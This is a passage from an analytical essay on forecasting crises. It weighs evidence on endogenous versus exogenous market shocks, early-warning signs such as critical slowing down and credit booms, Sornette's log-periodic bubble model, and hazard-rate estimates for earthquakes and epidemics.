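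Average volatility began to rise as much as 75 minutes before the clusters without news, but hardly rose before those with news. It then declined as about 1/*t*^0.40 after clusters without news and 1/*t*^0.68 after clusters with news, close to what the theory predicts with θ at 0.3. The rise and fall around clusters without news were asymmetric. In the fitted curves, extra volatility was about two and a half times as high one minute after a jump as one minute before. Marcaccioli and colleagues suggest that this may be because traders react to price trends as well as to volatility, or because news missing from the study's database caused some of these jumps.

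The exponents from the various studies are:

| Data | After an outside shock | After an inside shock |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon book sales | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| YouTube views | 1.4 or 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stock market volatility over days | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| US shares by the minute, 2004–2006 | 1 | 0.5 |
| US shares by the minute, 2015–2019 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

In every row, activity fades faster after an outside shock than after an inside one. But an exponent of 0.5 indicates an outside shock in the third row and an inside shock in the fourth, so someone who measures a single decline cannot tell its origin without comparable cases.

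Marcaccioli and colleagues also tested whether they could tell if an individual cluster of jumps was related to news without looking at the news itself. They took clusters of at least two jumps and kept those whose volatility they could fit reasonably well, which left 321 near news and 5,461 others. For each cluster, they measured the shape of the rise in volatility, the shape of the fall and the asymmetry between them. On clusters not used to fit the method, its average area under the curve (AUC) was 0.72. This means that, given one random cluster of each kind, the method would give the one near news a higher score 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

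This is a real but modest ability. A method with this score might catch half of the clusters near news while wrongly flagging a fifth of the others. It would flag about 160 clusters near news and 1,090 others. Only 13% of the flagged clusters would be near news, compared with under 6% of the whole sample.

### Large moves without news

Markets have shocks from within only if something other than outside news causes some large price movements. In 1989 the economists David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers reported that many large moves in the American stock market came on days without identifiable major news. They also had difficulty explaining more than a third of the variation in returns with news about the economy.

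Over shorter periods the gap is far wider. In a sample covering 149 days, Joulin and colleagues counted seven or eight jumps per share per day, but only one relevant news story every three days. A jump was about twice as likely as usual in the two minutes after a story, but the usual chance is only about 4% (assuming seven jumps in a 390-minute trading day), so most stories were not followed by a jump within two minutes. General news did not seem to explain the remaining jumps. Market-wide jumps coincided with 13% of the jumps in individual shares, compared with about 10% expected by chance, and including industry-wide jumps raised the figure only to 21%.

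These jumps are small compared with the events people usually call shocks. If a share normally moves by 0.05% a minute, a movement of just over 0.2% counts as a jump. Larger jumps are more likely to come with news. The number of jumps above a given size *s* falls roughly as 1/*s*^4 overall, but only as 1/*s*^2.7 for jumps with news. Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, extended these curves and found that jumps with news would become more common than jumps without it at about 60 times the normal movement, or 3% in a minute for the share in this example. No jump in the data came close to that size, so this figure is speculative. But it is a reason not to assume that large crises lack outside causes just because most small jumps do.

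Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and Marco Sammon studied larger movements. They collected next-day newspaper reports of more than 6,000 large daily moves in 16 national stock markets and recorded what the journalists thought had caused each one. Journalists usually offered an explanation, and the market tended to be calmer afterwards when the explanation was clear. But a journalist who has to write about a 3% fall can usually find some bad news to mention, so relying on these reports probably finds too many outside causes. Matching jumps against a news wire probably finds too few.

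The most recent of these studies, *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024), shows how large the second error may be. It examined 37,452 jumps in about 300 American shares between 2015 and 2022, and only 4.3% came within three minutes of a news item in its data. Without using the news data, it then compared activity in the hours before and after each jump using wavelets. These are short wave-shaped functions that measure how a series changes over different lengths of time. Roughly half of the jumps had more activity afterwards, as the theory predicts for outside shocks.

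Part of the gap between 4.3% and half comes from news that the records missed. For example, 248 shares jumped at 14:13 on 24 September 2019, when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, but the news labels did not connect the jumps with the announcement. Important company news also tends to come out when the market is closed, and studies of trading hours leave those periods out. Marcaccioli and colleagues also removed jumps shared by many companies. Their finding that about 1% of clusters occurred near news therefore does not mean that news causes only 1% of large price movements.

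Another part of the gap may come from contagion between shares. Aubrun and colleagues suspect that many joint jumps start when one share jumps for no outside reason and traders in other shares take this as news. They found that the number of shares in a joint jump roughly follows the distribution expected if jumps spread like a disease. If jumps do spread this way, the cause of the second share's jump is outside that share but inside the market.

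The shape of activity around a jump is also an imperfect guide to its origin. Traders become more active before a scheduled announcement, which may create a build-up much like that of a shock from within. Aubrun and colleagues also found jumps with more activity before than after, which the usual theory does not predict. Some of these may have come from scheduled announcements that turned out to be dull, although very few happened close to recorded news. So it seems fairly clear that many small jumps have no outside trigger of comparable size, but nobody has a reliable figure for the proportion, especially among the largest movements.

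### The dispute over the branching ratio

Another method estimates *n* from the timing of price changes, without using any news. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, did this for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. They divided each trading day from 1998 to 2010 into windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Within each window, they assumed the outside rate was constant and the influence of each price change died away exponentially. Their estimate of *n* rose from about 0.3 around 1999 to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, which suggests that by then earlier price changes were triggering more than 70% of new ones. They link the increase to the growth of automated trading.

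They also compared two days in 2010 on which prices fell by similar amounts. On 27 April, when the agency Standard & Poor's cut Greece's credit rating, *n* stayed at its usual level. On 6 May, the day of the "flash crash", a large sell order set off a rapid fall, and *n* rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. This fits the idea that the first fall came mainly from outside and the second mainly from within. But *n* counts price changes regardless of their size or direction, so it does not measure what proportion of either fall was endogenous. Some of the triggering may also be routine. An investor who splits a large order into small pieces, for example, will produce a string of related price changes without anyone imitating anyone else.

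Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Bouchaud thought these estimates were too low. In 2013 they studied the same contract but allowed price changes to have an influence for much longer, and found that *n* had been close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. On their account, automated trading had made the feedback faster but not stronger. Filimonov and Sornette had accepted that short windows bias *n* downwards, because an event triggered by something before the window opened looks as if it came from outside.

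Allowing for long memory creates the opposite problem. Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette argued in 2019 that changes in the outside rate can look like self-excitation. Suppose no event triggers another, and outside causes produce an average of 10 events in a quiet hour and 50 in a busy one, with equal numbers of quiet and busy hours. The hourly counts will average 30, with a variance of 30 + 20² = 430. In a self-exciting process with a constant outside rate, the variance of counts over long periods is 1/(1 − *n*)² times their average. An analyst who assumed a constant outside rate and applied this formula would estimate *n* at 0.74, although the true value is zero.

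When Wheatley and his co-authors allowed the outside rate to vary over time, they rejected the hypothesis that *n* was 1 in the markets they studied. But an analyst who let the outside rate vary freely from minute to minute could explain away any cluster, including those caused by feedback. Estimates of *n* therefore depend heavily on how smoothly the analyst assumes the outside rate changes, and the timing of price changes alone may not justify that assumption.

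The dispute affects the theory of peaks, because the slow declines appear only while *n* is effectively close to 1. With *n* at 0.7 and θ at 0.3, the decline would switch to the faster rate after about 55 times the shortest delay. If the fastest traders respond within a second, the switch would come after about a minute, but volatility after a jump declines slowly for much longer. Either *n* is higher than 0.7 over these longer periods, or something else explains the slow decline. Marcaccioli and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and treat the theory's formulas as a convenient way to describe their curves. That is reasonable, but the curves then support the existence of two patterns better than they support self-excitation as the cause.

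Filimonov and Sornette point out that the earlier studies of books and videos had selected blockbusters. A book or video is much more likely to become a blockbuster if *n* is close to 1, so values near 1 in these samples do not show that *n* is close to 1 for most books or videos.

### Sorting shocks after they have happened

In all the studies of peaks, researchers sorted shocks using data from after the event. The Amazon study required at least 15 days of sales after each peak. Crane and Sornette needed a video's total views to calculate the share that came on its busiest day. The AUC of 0.72 for price jumps partly reflects how volatility declined afterwards, so it does not measure how well anyone could have predicted the jumps. Even identifying a peak takes hindsight. Sales of *Heaven and Earth* peaked at the end of June 2002, but a bookseller at the time could not have known whether they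 would go higher in July.

The average build-up is also a product of hindsight to some extent. Researchers line up the peaks, look back and find that activity was rising, but this leaves out all the times when activity rose and then subsided without a peak. For the version of the process with exponential influence, one can calculate what a forecaster should expect at each moment. If the current rate is λ, its long-run average is *m* and the influence of each event dies away at a rate β, the expected change in λ per unit of time is

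−β(1 − *n*)(λ − *m*)

With *n* below 1, this is negative whenever activity is above average, so the best single forecast is a decline, even halfway up the largest peak of the year. Activity keeps rising only if further outside events arrive or existing events trigger more events than usual, and the forecaster cannot know either in advance.

But forecasting the average is different from forecasting the hazard rate. A further burst is more likely to carry activity past any given level when activity is already high, so a build-up could still be a useful precursor.

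## Whether warning signs give usable forecasts

A precursor can be real and still produce mostly false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose a banking crisis begins in 4% of years, and a warning system gives an alarm before 80% of crises but also in 10% of the years without one. In records covering 50 countries for 20 years each, there would be 40 crises and 960 years without one. The system would give 32 correct alarms and 96 false ones, so only one alarm in four would be correct. In general, if *b* is the base rate of crises, *d* the share of crises detected and *f* the rate of false alarms,

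chance of a crisis after an alarm = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Detecting more crises barely improves the reliability of the warnings. If a system caught every crisis but gave false alarms in 10% of quiet years, only 29% of its warnings would be correct. For half its warnings to be correct while it caught 80% of crises, it would have to cut false alarms to about 3% of quiet years.

Even so, an alarm that is right one time in four can be worth acting on. The chance of a crisis is 25% after an alarm and 0.9% without one, compared with 4% overall. If a precaution costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage when a crisis comes, a government that acts on four alarms will spend $4 billion and save $10 billion on average. The alarm also has to come early enough for the precaution to work.

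### Critical slowing down

Picture a ball resting in a bowl. If someone nudges it, it rolls back quickly when the sides are steep and slowly when they are shallow. As a system approaches a tipping point, where its present state stops being stable, the bowl gets shallower and the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down. The simplest model of it is

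d*x* = −*kx* d*t* + σ d*W*

where *x* is the distance from balance, *k* is the rate of return and the last term stands for random pushes of typical size σ. In this model, the variance of *x* is σ²/(2*k*), and the correlation between its value one day and the next (the lag-one correlation) is e^(−*k*). If *k* falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation goes from 0.37 to 0.90. A forecaster can look for both changes without knowing how the system works.

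Most of the change comes late, however. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, describe a market index *u* that can settle at either a high or a low level:

d*u*/d*t* = −*h* + 3*u* − *u*³

As the pressure *h* slowly grows, the high level falls a little. At the tipping point, *h* = 2, the high level disappears and the index collapses to the low level. The rate of return to the high level is 6 when *h* is zero, 4 when *h* is halfway to the tipping point, and about 1.2 when *h* is 95% of the way there. The variance therefore rises by only 50% by the halfway point, but is about five times its starting value by the 95% mark.

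Slowing down has had some success as a warning sign outside finance. Vasilis Dakos and his co-authors found rising correlation before abrupt changes in eight ancient climate records. Results for living systems are less consistent. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, a 2026 study of honey bee colonies, is one of several studies with negative results.

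Guttal and colleagues studied the Dow Jones index over the four years before each of its peaks ahead of the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They removed the slow trend and measured the variance and lag-one correlation of what remained in a sliding 500-day window. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but the correlation showed little or no trend. They also found no critical slowing down in two other American indices, a German one and a British one.

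In the simple model, the correlation depends only on *k*, while the variance also depends on σ. If variance rises and correlation does not, the pushes have become larger but the market still recovers from each one as quickly as before. Guttal and colleagues conclude that growing disturbances knocked the markets out of a state that was still stable. However, share prices behave much like a random walk, which does not return to any particular level, so much of the apparent return to balance may come from the way researchers remove the trend.

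Rising variance could be a warning sign by itself. In 115 years of data on the Dow, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods when variance rose especially strongly. They match five of these with the four major crashes and four with lesser crises, and count seven as false alarms. By this count 56% of the alarms were correct, but the matching is generous. One of the two alarms matched to the 1929 crash ended in May 1927, and one of the lesser crises was in Israel. The alarm for the crash of 2000 began in December 1995. Anyone who sold American shares then would have missed a doubling of the Dow, which stayed well above its 1995 level even at its low in 2002.

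The listed dates also show that the alarms covered about 22 of the 115 years, so some would have coincided with crises by chance. Still, all four major crashes came during an alarm or within ten days after one ended. Randomly placed alarms would match all four this closely less than one time in 500, so rising variance probably contains some information, provided that the researchers did not choose their threshold with these crashes in mind.

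*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) reports different results for some of the same crashes. The table gives its results as trends over roughly the 100 trading days before each crisis. +1 means the indicator rose throughout, and −1 means it fell throughout. The TED spread is a gap between two interest rates that widens when banks distrust one another.

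| Crisis and data | Trend in lag-one correlation | Trend in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, S&P 500 | +0.78 | +0.39 |
| 1997, Hong Kong shares | −0.29 | +0.78 |
| 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 | +0.50 |
| 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| 2008, TED spread | +0.49 | −0.86 |
| 2008, VIX | −0.60 | −0.74 |

Both indicators should rise as a tipping point approaches, but only the 1987 data show both rising. Even that case is doubtful, because Guttal and colleagues used longer windows to study the same index before the same crash and found no slowing down.

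A warning sign is also hard to refute if opposite changes both count as the sign. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) presents slower recovery, rising correlations and larger fluctuations as universal signs that a large transition is near. It then lists "often decreasing or stable volatility" among the precursors of the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and says people did not foresee these crashes because they failed to recognize the signs. If both larger and smaller fluctuations count as warnings, a forecaster will find a warning before almost any crash, and also on many days when no crash follows.

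In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) studied seven crashes in bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025, and dealt with the choice of windows by running each test with 39 combinations of settings. In the largest crash, on 10 October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions built with borrowed money. Before five of the crashes, the price's lag-one correlation rose significantly in 67% to 85% of the combinations. Before the other two, which followed sudden news about tariffs, it did so in only 3% and 10%.

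We would expect this pattern if crises from within give warnings and shocks from outside do not. Someone naming the two exceptions in advance would have had a 1 in 21 chance of being right by luck. But Garcia Seuma noticed the pattern after seeing the results and presents it as a hypothesis. One of the five crashes with a warning accompanied the American tariffs of April 2025. Their date had been announced, so the build-up before that crash may have come from traders anticipating an outside event.

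The same data show that conclusions drawn from one crash can easily be wrong. Before the October 2025 crash, the lag-one correlation rose in measures of borrowing and order flow but not in the price, which suggested that forecasters had been watching the wrong variable. Before the August 2024 crash, the pattern was almost the reverse. The only pattern common to all six crashes with data was a fall in the variance of the balance between aggressive buying and selling. Garcia Seuma compared this with 300 ordinary periods and found it very unlikely to be due to chance, but for two of the six crashes the fall was no larger than many in ordinary periods.

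Watching how traders interact may work better than watching a single time series. *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability* (2026) uses trading records from each virtual server on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and reports early signals of large price movements within days. The method needs further refinement before practical use.

### Booms in credit and asset prices

Lending booms give a slower warning, but the evidence for them is better. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. It counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed, or when there was a banking panic. By this definition, a crisis began in 4% of the years in the data.

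Growth in lending predicted crises only weakly by itself, but much better when combined with rising asset prices. Greenwood and colleagues put a country in the business "red zone" if, over the previous three years, its business debt had grown by more than about 9% of GDP and its share prices had risen by more than about 30% after inflation. These cut-offs mark the top fifth of debt growth and the top third of price growth in the whole sample. The household red zone uses household debt and house prices in the same way. After a red-zone year of either kind, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

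Greenwood and colleagues also counted the errors. In their "yellow zone", debt growth only had to be in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Type of alarm | Years with an alarm | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises with an alarm in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
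| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Both red zones at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
| Business yellow zone | 309 | 71 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more crises. When both zones were red, a crisis followed in nearly four out of five cases, but a government that waited for both to turn red would have had no warning of most crises.

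The alarms are much worse at predicting the year of a crisis. Of the 75 years in the business red zone, 10 had a crisis in the following year, 10 more in the year after and 14 more in the third year, but only two more in the fourth. The hazard rate therefore stayed high for three years and then dropped. A crisis began in 20 (13%) of the 151 years that came within three years of a business red zone. So someone who used the alarm to predict a crisis in a particular year would have been wrong about seven times in eight, though a prediction of a crisis within three years would have been right nearly half the time.

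Henry Paulson, the American treasury secretary during the 2008 crisis, has called such crises "unpredictable in terms of cause, timing, or the severity". Greenwood and colleagues cite him as an example of the view they reject. But they forecast whether a crisis will occur within a few years, rather than its cause, timing or severity. Their data partly support him on timing. The United States entered the household red zone in 2002, when their method would have put the chance of a crisis within three years at 31%, but the crisis did not come until 2007. By 2006 the figure had risen to 51%.

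The cut-offs depend on data from the whole period, so Greenwood and colleagues checked for hindsight by repeating the calculation with only the data available in each year. The extra chance of a crisis within three years fell from 38 percentage points to 34 in the business red zone, and from 30 to 24 in the household one. The result does not depend on 2008 either, since stopping the analysis in 2000 made almost no difference for businesses and strengthened the result for households. The idea that credit booms cause crises is also older than most of the evidence, as the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger were already arguing for it in the 1970s.

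The numbers are still less certain than they look. Denmark was in the business red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, which counts as three correct alarms for one crisis. Many other countries had booms and crises at the same time as Denmark. The relationship could also weaken if governments act on it, because a red zone that leads to tighter bank rules may not lead to a crisis.

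This sort of forecast can also cover a crisis that comes largely from abroad. In 2007, Germany was far from a red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in one. When Greenwood and colleagues added this global information, they estimated that Germany had a 37% chance of a crisis within three years, and one began in 2008.

### The log-periodic model of bubbles

Sornette and his collaborators have tried to forecast when a bubble will end, often to within a few weeks. They start from the idea that buyers imitate one another, so a rising price makes further rises faster. Suppose the growth rate of a price doubles whenever the price doubles. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next takes two, then one, and so on, and the price would become infinite after eight years. That growth can't continue until then, so the shape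 of the curve suggests a date by which the boom must end.

Their equation for the price *p* is a milder version of this, in which the growth rate becomes infinite at the end date *T* but the price does not:

ln *p*(*t*) = *A* + *B*(*T* − *t*)^*m* + *C*(*T* − *t*)^*m* × cos(ω ln(*T* − *t*) − φ)

Here *B* is negative and *m* is between 0 and 1, so the first two terms describe a price that rises faster as *T* approaches. The last term adds oscillations that also speed up, which Sornette and his collaborators attribute to competition between trend followers and traders who think the price is too high. The model is called log-periodic because the oscillations are regular in the logarithm of the time remaining. In more than thirty crashes, Johansen and Sornette found that ω was typically about 6.4 and *m* about 0.33. With that value of ω, each oscillation is about 2.7 times shorter than the one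 before. If one peak comes 27 months before *T*, the next ones come about 10, 3.7 and 1.4 months before it.

Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, describe the model's *T* as the most likely time for a crash. The crash can come earlier or not at all, and they estimate that about a third of bubbles end without one.

In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*, Johansen and Sornette used the log-periodic pattern to sort crashes by origin. They found 31 falls in the world's main stock indices that were too large to fit the distribution of smaller falls, then checked whether the pattern had come before each one. They classed 19 as endogenous, including the crashes of October 1929 and April 2000, and 10 as exogenous, including those that followed the German invasion of France in May 1940 and President Nixon's resignation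 in August 1974. They linked the other two to the long decline of Japanese shares after 1990.

Johansen and Sornette say that they define an endogenous bubble by the pattern, so every endogenous crash must have it. Their result is therefore not, on its own, evidence that most crashes come from within or that those crashes have warning signs. They also report that they could usually find a major piece of news for the falls without the pattern and not for the falls with it. This would be independent evidence if someone who did not know which falls had the pattern had searched for the news, but they searched for both the pattern and the news themselves. *Shocks, Crashes and Bubbles in Financial Markets* (Johansen and Sornette, 2010), a later version of the study, adds that falls without the pattern may have had other precursors, so the exogenous class could include crises from within that built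 up in some other way.

Like the studies of book sales and price jumps, this one looks backwards from the event. It shows that 19 of 31 extreme falls, or 61%, had the pattern beforehand, but not how often the pattern appears when no crash follows. Suppose extreme falls come in 4% of years and the pattern appears before 61% of them. An alarm based on the pattern would be right about a third of the time if the pattern also appeared in 5% of the other years, but only 11% of the time if it appeared in 20% of them. The 20% rate is plausible because an equation with seven adjustable numbers can fit many price histories.

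Forecasts made in advance are a better test. Yan and colleagues describe two that they consider successful. The first concerned the price of oil, which peaked on 3 July 2008. Their 80% interval for the end of the bubble ran from 17 May to 14 July, but they calculated it after the crash, using data up to late May. The second, posted online on 10 July 2009, concerned Shanghai shares. It gave a 60% chance that the bubble would end between 17 and 27 July and an 80% chance that it would end between 10 July and 10 August. Shares fell by more than 5% on 29 July, recovered to a peak on 4 August, and lost 22% over the whole of August. The peak was outside the narrower window but inside the wider one. Such windows should sometimes miss, so the Shanghai forecast was reasonable, but Yan and colleagues presented these cases because they had gone well.

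To avoid this kind of selection, Sornette and his group began a public experiment in November 2009. They kept their forecasts secret for six months and published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a code that would change if anyone altered a single letter. They promised to reveal every forecast, right or wrong. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) reports the results for the first four. Brazilian shares and gold changed course inside the forecast windows. A bubble in European corporate bonds had ended just before the forecast, and cotton prices showed no clear change.

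A larger round followed in November 2010. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, named 27 bubbles and gave windows for the end of 25 of them. They later scored each window as good, middling or bad, using a method they describe as "somewhat subjective", and gave at least 15 the best score and at least three the worst. By their account, at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data they used, so the many successes may amount to little more than one correct forecast about world markets in November 2010. Assets that the model had not identified as bubbles probably fell that week too, but the experiment did not compare the two groups.

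The group also counted a change to slower growth as the end of a bubble, which makes success more likely than if only a crash counted. Bubbles like those that ended in 1987, 2000 and 2008 come once or twice a decade. Sornette and colleagues included smaller events because they thought a reliable test on the large ones alone would take longer than an academic career. The record is therefore too short to show whether the model can forecast the crises that matter most.

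The group's most systematic test was of the opposite event, the end of a long fall. Yan and colleagues trained a method on American share prices from before 1975 and used it to forecast rebounds from 1975 to 2009. They defined a rebound as a day when the price was the lowest within 200 days on either side, and kept each alarm on for at least 40 days. The method caught more rebounds than random alarms covering the same amount of time would have. This is evidence that the equation detects a real pattern, although a method that recognises steep falls may find low points even if the oscillations have no predictive value.

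### Large avalanches and dragon-kings

All these methods assume that a market changes visibly before a large crisis, but a market in a state of self-organised criticality may not. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced this idea in 1987 with a computer model of a sandpile. Grains land one at a time on a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and sends one to each of its neighbours, which may then topple too. The pile steepens until one more grain might move nothing or set off an avalanche across the whole grid, and it stays in roughly that state from then on.

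Critical slowing down gives no warning of a large avalanche in the sandpile, because the pile is already at the critical point before small avalanches as well as large ones. The early stages of an avalanche also reveal little about its final size. In the theory of self-exciting events, a branching ratio of one means that each event triggers one more on average. If the number triggered varies at random, about 8% of avalanches reach 100 events and 0.8% reach 10,000, so an avalanche that has reached 100 events has only about a one in ten chance of reaching 10,000.

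The sandpile is unpredictable only to someone with limited information. Anyone who knew the height of every square and where the next grain would land could work out the whole avalanche beforehand. Doing the same for a stock market would require knowing how much every trader had borrowed and what would make each of them sell. Regulators could collect more of this information than they do, but traders would change their positions while it was being collected.

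Sornette argues that the largest crises are produced by a different mechanism from smaller ones, which makes them much larger than the distribution of other events would suggest. He calls them dragon-kings. If he is right, forecasters could look for traces of that mechanism even if most ordinary falls are unpredictable. His evidence includes the 31 extreme falls. At least 98% of falls in the markets he and Johansen studied fit a smooth curve close to an exponential, but the largest lie well beyond it.

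But whether a fall is an outlier depends on the curve. Suppose 1% of falls exceed 8%. If the distribution is exponential, one in 10,000 will exceed 16% and one in a million will exceed 24%, so a fall of 24% would seem to need a special explanation. If the share of falls exceeding a given size is instead inversely proportional to the cube of that size, one in 2,700 will exceed 24%, so such a fall is rare but needs no special explanation. Johansen and Sornette chose their curve because it fitted the smaller falls conveniently, and they admit that their definition of an outlier is not quite objective.

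Even if dragon-kings exist, they need not be predictable or come from within the market. Johansen and Sornette themselves classified 10 of the 31 extreme falls as exogenous. The two theories may each be right about different crises. A housing boom that builds over five years leaves traces in lending statistics, which fits Sornette's view, while a sudden fall in a single share on an ordinary afternoon looks more like an avalanche in the sandpile model.

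### Tipping through noise or fast change

A system can also tip while it is still far from any tipping point. If random pushes are large enough, a few in the same direction will sometimes throw the ball out of a bowl that is as steep as ever. Guttal and colleagues simulated a market in which traders copy one another's optimism or pessimism and prices occasionally collapse. Over 5,000 simulations, neither variance nor correlation showed a consistent trend before a collapse, even though the crises were entirely endogenous, with all the disturbances coming from the traders. If the strength of the pushes and the shape of the bowl stay the same, the hazard rate is roughly constant, and a forecaster can do little better than give the long-run odds, as with earthquakes.

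Guttal and colleagues distinguish this from a case where the pushes gradually become stronger. Variance then rises before a crash, as it did in the crashes they studied. From this warning, a forecaster can learn only that the hazard has increased. A market could remain in that condition for years, or the pushes could weaken again.

A system can also fail because conditions change too quickly. If someone slides the bowl slowly across a table, the ball stays near the bottom, but if they jerk it sideways, the ball may go over the rim even though the bowl never became shallower. Similarly, a bank might easily replace depositors who leave at 1% a month but fail if 20% leave in a day. Measuring how well it had coped with small withdrawals would not reveal this risk.

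Fast change also makes a real slowdown in a market's recovery from shocks hard to measure. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) tested whether variance and lag-one correlation in small investors' orders could predict changes in how trading by institutions affected prices. Its AUC scores were between 0.504 and 0.560, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its explanation is that herding starts too suddenly for warning signs to build up. That may be true, but the test used windows of only 20 days, and a correlation of 0.37 estimated from 20 observations has a standard error of about 0.2. If the market's recovery rate had halved, the correlation would have risen from 0.37 to 0.61, a change barely larger than the standard error.

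Taking measurements more often would not solve this problem. In the simple model of slowing down, the standard error of an estimate of *k* is about √(2*k*/*L*), which depends on the length of the record, *L*, but not on the number of observations in it. If *k* is 0.1 per day, 20 days of data give a standard error of 0.1, as large as *k*. Reducing the error to a third of *k* takes about 180 days of data, and a market that loses its stability over a few weeks will have crashed long before then.

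## How often shocks from outside occur

When a shock comes without usable warning, a forecaster can still estimate its hazard rate, which is enough for some purposes. For example, an engineer deciding how strong to make a bridge needs to know only the chance that a nearby fault will slip during the bridge's life.

### The constant-rate model

The simplest model assumes that events happen independently of one another at a constant rate λ. The number of events in *t* years then follows a Poisson distribution:

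P(*k* events) = (λ*t*)^*k* × e^(−λ*t*) / *k*!

The chance of at least one event in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the average number of events per year. For small rates, this is almost the same as compounding a yearly chance. At 2% a year, the chance rises from about 18% over ten years to 64% over fifty. So a "once in fifty years" disaster does not occur in more than a third of fifty-year periods.

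Even someone who knew the rate exactly could not say how many events would occur in a century. At 2% a year the average is two, but 14% of centuries would have none and 14% would have four or more. The gaps between events average 50 years, but half are shorter than 35 years and 18% are shorter than ten. Two events in a decade are therefore weak evidence that the rate has risen. An event is never overdue in this model, because the chance for next year is still 2% after a century without one.

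### Estimating a rate from few events

Nobody knows the true rate of these shocks, and that uncertainty usually matters more than chance variation around the rate. Suppose a kind of disaster has happened once in the past hundred years. The simplest estimate is 1% a year, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.6%. At the top of this range, we would expect five or six disasters in a century and would see one or none only 2.5% of the time. At the bottom, we would see even one only 2.5% of the time. The chance of a disaster in the next thirty years could therefore be anywhere from under 1% to 81%.

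The range narrows slowly as the number of recorded events grows. With ten events, the top is still about four times the bottom, and with a hundred it is one and a half times.

Researchers can get more events by pooling countries. If 50 countries had 100 disasters between them in a century, the estimate would be 2% per country per year, with a range of only 1.6% to 2.4%. But this assumes that every country has the same rate. If half of them had a rate of 0.5% and half a rate of 3.5%, the average would still be 2%, four times the rate in the safer countries and a little over half the rate in the others. Pooling in this way also assumes that the disasters were independent, which Barro's economic disasters were not, since most came from the two world wars or the Great Depression.

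### Earthquakes

Large earthquakes on a single fault may not fit the constant-rate model, because strain must build up again after each one. The best-known case is the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off Japan's Pacific coast where one plate of the earth's crust slides beneath another. It has produced at least nine earthquakes of around magnitude 8 or 9 since the year 684, the latest in 1946. A constant rate based on these nine gives an 18% chance of another within thirty years, with a range of about 9% to 32%.

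A Japanese government panel gives much higher figures. *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, explains how the panel calculated them. The panel's earlier method assumed that a bigger slip releases more strain, so the next earthquake takes longer to come. The panel judged the size of each slip by how far it had raised the ground at one port, and had this measurement for only three earthquakes, those of 1707, 1854 and 1946. In 2013 this method put the probability of an earthquake within thirty years at 60–70%, and in January 2025 at about 80%. An official quoted by Fortune (2025) said the probability was rising by about one percent a year.

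In September 2025 the panel allowed for errors in the port measurements and widened its estimate to a range of 60% to 90% or more. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gives the upper figure as 94.5%. The panel also published a range of 20–50% from the model it uses for other faults, which does not need the port measurements. In that model, strain builds up steadily, with random disturbances, until the fault breaks. Averaged over thirty years, the lower range corresponds to a hazard of about 0.7–2.3% a year and the higher one to about 3–9%.

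The panel said it could not decide scientifically between the two models, but it recommended emphasising the higher range as a precaution. That recommendation is not evidence that the higher range is more accurate, though it may be sensible advice for people living on the coast. Naoshi Hirata, who heads the panel, said the earthquake might come within a year or might be more than thirty years away. Either outcome would be compatible with both ranges.

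In January 2026 the panel raised its thirty-year probability of a large earthquake off Nemuro, in northern Japan, from about 80% to about 90%. The panel recalculates the figure each year, and in its model the passage of time is enough to raise it. Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026) notes that the figure keeps rising unless the expected earthquake happens. A rise of this kind is therefore not a precursor like the ones in the previous section. Checking the panel's probabilities would require data from many faults over several decades.

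### Epidemics

Pandemics as severe as the influenza of 1918 are too rare for a direct count to show how often they occur. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) therefore pooled 395 epidemics of many diseases between 1600 and 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. For each epidemic with adequate records, they calculated an intensity, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population.

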